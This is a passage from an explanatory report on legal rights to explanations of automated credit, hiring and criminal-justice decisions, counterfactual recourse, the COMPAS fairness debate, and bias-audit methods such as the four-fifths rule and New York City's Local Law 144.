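Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself count as such a decision. Until 2025, it was unclear how much a company had to reveal.

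In the case that settled much of this question, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the logic of the assessment nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing the judgment didn't know what to order the company to do, so it asked the EU's highest court.

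On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. This is right for the 500-tree ensemble, whose 127,500 questions would mean nothing to an applicant. The invented scorecard is a harder case, since an applicant could almost understand its one line of arithmetic without an explanation, but even there the lender would have to show how the formula applied to her.

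The words "actually applied" should also rule out a general leaflet about credit scoring. They arguably make it risky to rely on a method like LIME, which describes a simpler substitute for the model, unless the company can show that the substitute is accurate for that customer.

The court suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It presented this as one appropriate way to explain a decision, so a company could still choose another.

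If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer can see. A national law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This is a sensible compromise because the company doesn't judge its own claim to secrecy.

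But Europeans have to ask for this information, whereas a US lender must contact the applicant without being asked. The Austrian customer also had to win one case and begin a second before it was clear what the company had to tell her, and few people would do that for a phone contract.

### Newer rights in the EU and Spain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions in which a person takes part. Someone can ask for an explanation if a bank or employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank or employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring and hiring both count as high-risk uses. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

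Although the AI Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, applicants probably can't count on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for such systems in lending and hiring until that date.

Spain has gone further for people who already have a job. Royal Decree 723/2026 took effect on 5 October 2026. According to Rijo's *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (2026), employers must tell each worker in writing that they use automated decision systems. Where a system helps decide pay, hours, tasks, promotion, dismissal or other working conditions, the employer must also explain the criteria and rules it follows. New employees get this information before they start. Existing employees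 can request it, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's press release, *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (2026), gives the deadline as "30 days", without "working", which would be shorter.

The decree generally covers employment that lasts more than four weeks, so an applicant whom the software rejected still has to rely on data protection law. An employee learns the system's general rules, but these may not explain why it gave him fewer shifts last month.

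### Colorado's notice within 30 days

Rejected job applicants in the United States usually have no right to reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover hiring. Colorado will give them part of one. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, a deployer has to send a notice if its system materially influenced a decision that went against someone. The law covers jobs, lending, housing, insurance and several other areas. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must provide:

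- a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it;
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct false data and to ask for human review.

The statute doesn't require employers to give the principal reasons for a refusal. An employer might comply by writing that software ranked the applications and a recruiter interviewed the top ten, which wouldn't tell an applicant why she ranked eleventh. The state's attorney general is writing rules that could demand more. Under the August 2026 draft, an employer that can't explain how the tool influenced the decision would fail the notice duty, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*. The CFPB took the same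 position on credit in 2022.

For lenders, a federal adverse action notice also counts as the Colorado notice, but only if it meets Colorado's requirements. A federal notice that lists only card use and credit history would fall short because it doesn't mention the software's role or the applicant's rights under Colorado law. Instead of sending a second letter, the lender can add a brief statement that an automated system influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using those rights. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) welcomed the August draft for specifying what a federal notice must contain to meet the state's requirements.

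Colorado also treats secrecy differently from the EU court. A deployer may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person that it has done so. The statute doesn't send the disputed information to a court or authority to weigh the competing interests, so a rejected applicant may learn only that something was withheld.

It isn't clear how soon anyone will enforce the notice. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date in *A view from DC*. But the AI company xAI had sued over the law's predecessor, and a federal court order in that case also covers any replacement. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado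 AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold. Individuals can't sue under the law.

The rules were also still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to give businesses at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

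### Counterfactual explanations

The most practical kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it, but none of these laws directly requires it. The refused applicant could be told, "If you had used 35% of your card limit instead of 80%, you would have got the loan." That drop of 45 percentage points would add 90 points to her score on the scorecard, raising it from 290 to exactly 380.

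To find such a statement, software looks for an imaginary applicant who resembles her as closely as possible but gets the desired score. It searches for the inputs *x*′ that minimize

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f* is the lender's model, *x* is the real applicant and *y*′ is the target score, 380. The function *d* measures how different the imaginary applicant is from the real one, and λ sets how much weight to give to hitting the target. The software raises λ until the imaginary applicant's score is close enough to 380.

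The lender can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on the changed inputs, so the statement doesn't depend on an approximation. A counterfactual also reveals little about the formula, which weakens the trade-secret objection.

But the closest alternative may be useless to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose this is 5 years for credit history and 20 percentage points for card use. Cutting card use by 45 percentage points is then a change of 45 / 20 = 2.25 units. Nine more years of history would also add 90 points to her score, but is a change of only 9 / 5 = 1.8 units. So the software would report that she needed 15 years of credit history instead of six. This is true, and it might help her contest the decision if the lender had recorded her history wrongly, but if the record is right, she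 can only wait nine years.

Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several counterfactuals, which makes it more likely that one is useful. But the lender still chooses which ones to offer, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this choice gives the lender considerable power over the applicant. For example, a lender whose scorecard also deducted points for living in a poor neighbourhood could give accurate advice about card use and never mention the deduction. Counterfactuals should therefore supplement the principal reasons rather than replace them.

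### Recourse: changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) dealt with the problem of useless advice in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define recourse as a person's ability to get the decision she wants from a fixed model by changing inputs that she can actually alter. Their software looks for the action *a* that solves

minimize cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) ≥ 380 and *a* being possible for this person

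The lender has to specify what is possible. Age can't be an action, and credit history can grow only by one year per year. The cost should reflect how hard each change is. The refused applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so her options include:

| Change | New score | What she would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Card use from 80% to 35% | 380 | Pay off $2,250 |
| One more year of history, card use to 40% | 380 | Wait a year and pay off $2,000 |
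| Nine more years of history | 380 | Wait nine years |

For a linear model such as the scorecard, the method can also prove that no permitted change would be enough. Take another applicant, with one year of credit history, 20% card use and a missed payment in the past year. He has 350 + 10 − 40 = 320 points. Paying off his card would bring him to only 360, so nothing he can do this month will get him the loan. If he misses no payments for a year, he will have 370 points, and lowering his card use to 15% will then bring him to 380. A useful notice would tell him to wait, so that he doesn't apply again too early and get another refusal.

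A lender can run this calculation on many past applicants before it uses a scorecard. This would show how many people the scorecard leaves with no way to qualify and whether they belong disproportionately to one group, neither of which an accuracy test would reveal.

However, advice can go out of date if the lender changes its model. If the lender raises its threshold to 390 while the applicant is paying off her card, she will have spent $2,250 and still be refused. The lender could promise to honour its advice for, say, six months, but it would lose money if the old scorecard proved too lenient. An applicant told to use a smaller share of her card limit could also game the advice by raising the limit instead of repaying anything, so the lender should tell her to pay off debt.

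### Do notices help people?

The best evidence on correcting errors comes from a US Federal Trade Commission study that Congress ordered. In the study, published in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found and disputed at least one error that might matter. Credit bureaus then changed a report for 21% of all participants, and 13% saw their credit score change. About 5% improved enough to move into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

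Errors were common, and disputes often worked. But the participants hadn't just received an adverse action notice, and most refused applicants don't have an expert to help them. The study measured what careful checking can achieve, but not how many people check their reports because of a notice. In a 2015 follow-up with 121 participants whose disputes hadn't ended in the correction they wanted, the agency found that nearly 70% still believed their report was wrong.

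The closest evidence on applicants' later success is a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021). Borrowers randomly chosen to receive messages saying they could look up their credit score later had slightly fewer late payments and slightly higher scores than the others. This suggests that information about credit can change behaviour a little, though the borrowers hadn't just been refused credit, and the messages directed them to a score rather than to the reasons for a decision.

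Research on explanations has mostly measured opinions. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) showed people automated decisions, including ones about loans, with different styles of explanation and asked how fair the decisions seemed. No style was clearly the best. People's sense of fairness matters, but a reassuring explanation could discourage someone from disputing a wrong decision.

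A lender could run a fairly simple trial by randomly sending some refused applicants the usual reasons, and others the same reasons plus a change that would get them approved. It could then count how many people in each group corrected an error, applied again, got a loan and repaid it. If the lender instead compared people who followed its advice with people who didn't, the first group might do better simply because they had the money to pay off a credit card. No such trial seems to have been published for credit, and the research gap is larger for hiring, since employers have rarely had to give reasons at all.

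## What may defendants and courts know about a risk score?

A US lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for its decision. No nationwide rule gives a defendant with a high risk score the same right, so what he can find out depends on the tool and the state. If the court uses the Public Safety Assessment, he can look up the formula and recalculate his score by hand. If it uses COMPAS, he may be able to check some of the facts behind the score, but not how much each fact counted. Judges have been more willing to order access to secret software when prosecutors use it to prove guilt.

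### A secret formula and a published one

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the US news organization ProPublica, reported that courts used risk scores at every stage of a criminal case. At bail, a score can help a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial. At sentencing, the judge may see one in the presentence report, which describes the defendant's background. A parole board may consider a score when deciding whether to release a prisoner early.

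COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff answer the others from criminal records. The software combines the answers into scales, such as one for history of violence. It then adds up the scales and two facts about age, using secret weights, and ranks the total against a reference group to produce a score from 1 to 10. Because the score is a ranking, a 7 doesn't mean a 70% risk. Northpointe gave ProPublica the outline of its formula but said the specific calculations were proprietary.

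The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses only nine facts, all about age, the current charge and the defendant's record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, from an initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists the facts that feed into each of three predictions. The PSA rates the risk of a missed court hearing and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it flags some people as at risk of arrest for a violent offence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) published the points. These are the ones for missing a hearing:

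| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing has 4 points, which the PSA converts to a 4 on its scale of 1 to 6. If a clerk recorded the missed hearing by mistake, the defendant should have 2 points, which convert to a 3. If the pending charge was the mistake, he should have 3 points, which also convert to a 4. His lawyer can quickly work out which errors are worth disputing.

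Each local court system has to write its own matrix that matches risk scores to conditions of release, so a score of 4 could mean a text-message reminder in one county and regular meetings with an officer in another. A defendant needs to see the matrix as well as the points, because the scoring formula doesn't determine the conditions of release.

A published formula can also rest on incomplete data. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says the PSA's creators collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail (the selective labels problem again) or the data had gaps.

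### Why Eric Loomis lost

The best-known ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, from July 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three measures. The report warned that risk scores shouldn't determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing anyway, and the judge cited the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation.

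Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he couldn't check a score's accuracy without knowing how the software weighed the facts. He also objected that COMPAS described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The trial judge had seen the same report as Loomis, so the sentence did not rely on evidence hidden only from the defence. He had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. On individual treatment, the court thought a group-based score could still help a judge who weighed it with other facts.

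The reply about accuracy is weak, because checking the answers doesn't reveal whether the software combined them sensibly. For example, Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. They couldn't settle this because the method was secret. The court approved the use of sex, reasoning that it makes predictions more accurate, but didn't establish how COMPAS used it.

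Loomis's case did lead to limits. Wisconsin judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps the weights and the method of calculation secret;
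- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- the developer designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Critics object that none of these warnings lets anyone check a score. A judge who reads that some studies found racial differences still can't tell whether a defendant's score of 8 should have been 6, so she can ignore the score or trust it but can't correct it. One Wisconsin justice, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

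The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Idaho took the opposite approach in a 2019 statute on pretrial risk tools, which opens the data and records behind the tools to public inspection and lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated. A developer can't use trade secrecy to block a request for this information in a criminal case.

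### Access to software that helps prove guilt

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ruled very differently on a DNA program. Police had found a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private firm. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more probable the DNA data are if the defendant contributed to a sample than if an unrelated person did. The program linked Pickett to the revolver.

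A co-founder of Cybergenetics testified at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use at trial. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need may examine the code of such novel DNA software and records of its design, tests and known bugs. A judge must consider whether experts support the request, how precise it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant to the case. The court found that Pickett had met this test, and it addressed the trade-secret objection with a protective order, which restricts who may see the code and what they may do with it.

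The court had good evidence that reviewing code can reveal errors. An earlier review in New Jersey had found significant errors in the code of a police breathalyzer. In 2017, reviewers found that a DNA program used in thousands of New York City cases was unreliable and didn't work as intended. Analysts had also found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, that led to misleading results. These findings don't prove that TrueAllele is wrong, and the appeals court decided only that the defence could examine its code.

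Later the same month, a federal judge found this reasoning persuasive in another TrueAllele case. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey appeals court largely sided with a defendant who wanted information about the face-recognition software that police used to identify him.

These rulings concern evidence for a trial, where a judge must decide whether a method is reliable before a jury hears about it. The usual rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail or sentencing. Draft Rule 707, a federal proposal from August 2025, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. It wouldn't apply to bail or sentencing, which the federal rules exempt, and it can't take effect before December 2027.

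As a result, a defendant may get to inspect the software that helps convict him but not the software that helps decide whether he goes to prison. It's hard to see a good reason for this difference, since a defence expert could examine the COMPAS weights under a protective order just as easily as the code of a DNA program.

### What ProPublica found, and Northpointe's reply

Outsiders can test a secret score if they have enough scores and outcomes. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016), ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone COMPAS rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched names and birth dates with court records to see who faced a new charge within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their error tables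 cover 7,214 people, the same number that Dressel and Farid later used to compare COMPAS with simple rules.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years, by this measure | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who didn't reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
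| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Northpointe replied with the last row, arguing that a higher-risk score indicated about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that it was calibrated for both races.

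According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, so its reoffending rate was 45.1% when it should have been about 36.2%. The mistake also affects the last row of the table, which Northpointe relied on. But it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

### How both sides could be right

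Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness makes ProPublica's kind impossible when two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only counting. Take *N* people, of whom a share *p* (the base rate) will reoffend. The tool flags a share TPR of these, the true positive rate, so it correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flagged people who reoffend. For every person flagged correctly, the tool then flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who don't reoffend gives

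false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly | 233 | 93 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12% without making its flags less reliable would mean catching only 17.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 70%.

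The difference in base rates explains most, but not all, of the gap between the Broward false positive rates. By the formula, if COMPAS had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would still be only about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The actual white rate was 23%, mainly because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of white reoffenders.

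Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher threshold. These differences persisted among defendants with few earlier offences.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. They asked for three things: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

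*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

*y* must equal 1 − *x* if the base rate is 50%, and a quarter of 1 − *x* if it is 20%. Both equations can hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the score never makes a mistake. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one of the three conditions must fail. This also applies to a judge who estimates risks without software.

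The theorem shows that no tool could have satisfied everyone, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Which measure matters more depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone flagged the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who won't reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. With Broward's gap of 21 percentage points and a 12-month difference between those sentences, Black defendants who won't reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who won't reoffend. If a flag led only to a reminder about a court date, the same gap would matter much less.

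She suggests that a court might sometimes accept flags that are less reliable for one group in order to balance the error rates between groups. One way to balance them is to set a different threshold for each group, but this may itself be discriminatory.

### Rearrest is not the same as crime

All these numbers depend on who came to the attention of the police. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people in the "didn't reoffend" rows may have committed a crime without getting caught.

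If police arrest the same share of reoffenders in every group, comparisons between groups are less of a problem. But suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The rearrest rates are 30% and 20%, so a score calibrated to rearrest will rate the first group as riskier, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

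If each group's arrest rate is the same at every level of risk, a 30% score would also mean a 40% chance of committing a crime in the first group and a 60% chance in the second. Northpointe's defence would then fail, because people flagged in the two groups would have the same chance of rearrest but different chances of committing a crime. ProPublica's false positive rates would be unreliable too, since some of the people counted as "harmless" would have committed crimes without being arrested.

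The mathematics still holds whichever outcome a court measures. But nobody knows how much of Broward's 12-point difference in base rates reflects crime and how much reflects policing, so it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as a fact about the defendants. Records of missed hearings, one of the PSA's three outcomes, depend less on the police because the court keeps them.

### What secrecy did to the debate

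Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that both sides were arguing about the wrong question. People can't properly debate the fairness of a formula they can't see, and they may misjudge it if they try.

Their main example is age. Northpointe's documentation described the violence score as a weighted sum that included the defendant's age. For people with no criminal record and the lowest-risk answers, the score should therefore depend almost entirely on age, and the lowest scores plotted against age should form a straight line. In the Broward data, the slope changed instead. The lowest violence score dropped by about 0.2 for each year of age up to 22, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

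This matters for race because Black defendants in Broward tended to be younger. Using a regression, ProPublica had also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, records and later offences. If the regression modelled the effect of youth incorrectly, some of that effect could have shown up as an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores, adding race to a model barely improved its predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

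They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. It would still flag Black defendants who don't reoffend more often than white defendants who don't, but everyone could see why and argue about whether age should count.

The reconstruction also has weaknesses. Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but the published regression sorted people into three age bands, a crude method that treats an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old but doesn't assume a straight line. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, some of which may be proxies for race, so only Northpointe could check their conclusion.

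Jackson and Mendoza, who worked for the company, replied in 2020 that the published equation was only an informal description. Rudin and her co-authors answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that practitioners and reporters could easily read the equation as they had. If the company is right, specialists misunderstood COMPAS after reading its documentation, which supports the main point Rudin and her co-authors were making.

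Secrecy can also hide mistakes in a defendant's file. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward records with long or serious criminal histories and the lowest possible score. One man's record included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. According to the documentation, only the age terms can lower a score, so the researchers suspected that staff had entered some records wrongly or left them out. But their own results cast doubt on the documentation, so the formula might instead differ from its description, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

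Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He couldn't get the decision changed, because without the formula he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. His case is evidence against the Wisconsin court's view that a defendant can protect himself by checking the questions and answers. The lawyer in the PSA example, by contrast, could show the effect of the clerk's mistake with simple addition.

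Anyone who has both a defendant's file and the scoring formula can look for typing errors and work out whether they changed the score. Publishing the formula doesn't prevent those errors. In California, someone entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. A court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

### The EU ban on predicting crime from profiling

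Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of personal data. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own.

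The ban has an exception for systems that help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police could use software to help assess a suspect whom a camera had recorded at the scene, but not to pick out a likely burglar from his age, address and debts. According to the preamble, the ban also doesn't cover software that looks for financial fraud in suspicious transactions or helps customs officers use known trafficking routes to find drugs. Nor does it generally cover systems that predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

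The ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely". A reoffending score based on convictions and pending charges, like the PSA, probably isn't covered, and a table of points that a clerk can add up by hand might not count as an AI system. COMPAS would be a harder case because it mixes criminal records with questions about work and personal circumstances. A developer might try to escape the ban by adding one minor fact about an offence to a personality profile, but under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025, any additional facts must contribute meaningfully to the assessment.

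Since August 2025, companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. There is little public evidence so far that authorities have enforced the ban against a particular system. Tools that predict reoffending without relying solely on profiling are high-risk under the Act, but the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European defendant with such a score must rely mainly on data protection law and national criminal procedure to find out how the software produced it.

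## How are systems tested for discrimination, and do the audits work?

A tester can compare how often a system selects people from different groups, or change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. Each method finds problems that the other misses. There is much less evidence that laws requiring these tests protect anyone. New York City has required annual audits of some hiring software since 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers there found only 18 published audit reports. Lenders are under less pressure to test their models because in July 2026 the federal regulator removed unintentional discrimination from its main rule on credit.

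### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women on to a recruiter, the ratio for women is 35% / 50% = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for all kinds of hiring tests, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

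The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so testers usually add a test of statistical significance. They calculate

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, and *p* is the selection rate for everyone together. If the tool really treated both groups alike, *z* would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. The two tests can easily disagree:

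| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The employer in the second row fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could well be due to chance. The employer in the third row passes, even though its gap is unlikely to be due to chance and 200 more women would have been selected at the men's rate.

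The result of a test also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the common threshold of 0.8, but the lender refuses people in the second group five times as often.

Combining jobs can hide a problem too. A tool that favours men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts might have an overall ratio close to 1. Neither calculation accounts for qualifications, so a gap may reflect a real difference in experience, and a tool that turns away better-qualified women may still produce equal rates. Equal selection rates are only one measure of fairness and can conflict with others, such as calibration and equal error rates.

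### Applications that differ only in the name

Economists test human recruiters more directly by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and counting the replies. The largest recent US experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Software is much easier to test this way because a researcher can run the same model on thousands of pairs.

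Since everything else in the pair is the same, a consistent difference must come from the name. A name can also suggest income or education, so the cause may not be race alone. But testers can't use identical applications to measure the effect of facts that differ between groups in real life. The invented scorecard would pass this test because it has no entry for a name, yet it would still reject many young applicants for their short credit histories. A tester would notice this only by comparing approval rates across age groups.

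An impact ratio can also miss discrimination. If a tool marks down Black names, but one employer's Black applicants happen to be better qualified than its other applicants, the employer's ratio could still look fine.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender whose model has a low impact ratio may reply that it needs the model to predict defaults. US law has traditionally assessed this defense under the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers rules that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. A claimant first shows that the rule falls more heavily on the group. The company can then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet that need with a smaller disparity.

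Learned models make such alternatives easier to find, because many different models often predict about equally well (the Rashomon set). Software can look for the model *f* that solves

minimize disparity(*f*), subject to error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the lender will accept. Suppose the lender's scorecard approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in another, a ratio of 0.70. The software tries a version that stops adding points after eight years of credit history. This version approves 590 and 480, a ratio of 0.81, and its AUC is 0.740 instead of 0.742. The lender would then struggle to explain why it needs the original.

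A search covers only the models that someone thought to try, so failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists. A small improvement may be a fluke of the test data, so the lender should confirm it on new applicants. The selective labels problem also limits how well the lender can compare the models' errors.

The tester also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Except for mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so testers estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds errors.

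### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. A bias audit is a test, usually by an outside party, of whether a system's outputs differ between groups. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers and employment agencies in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year.

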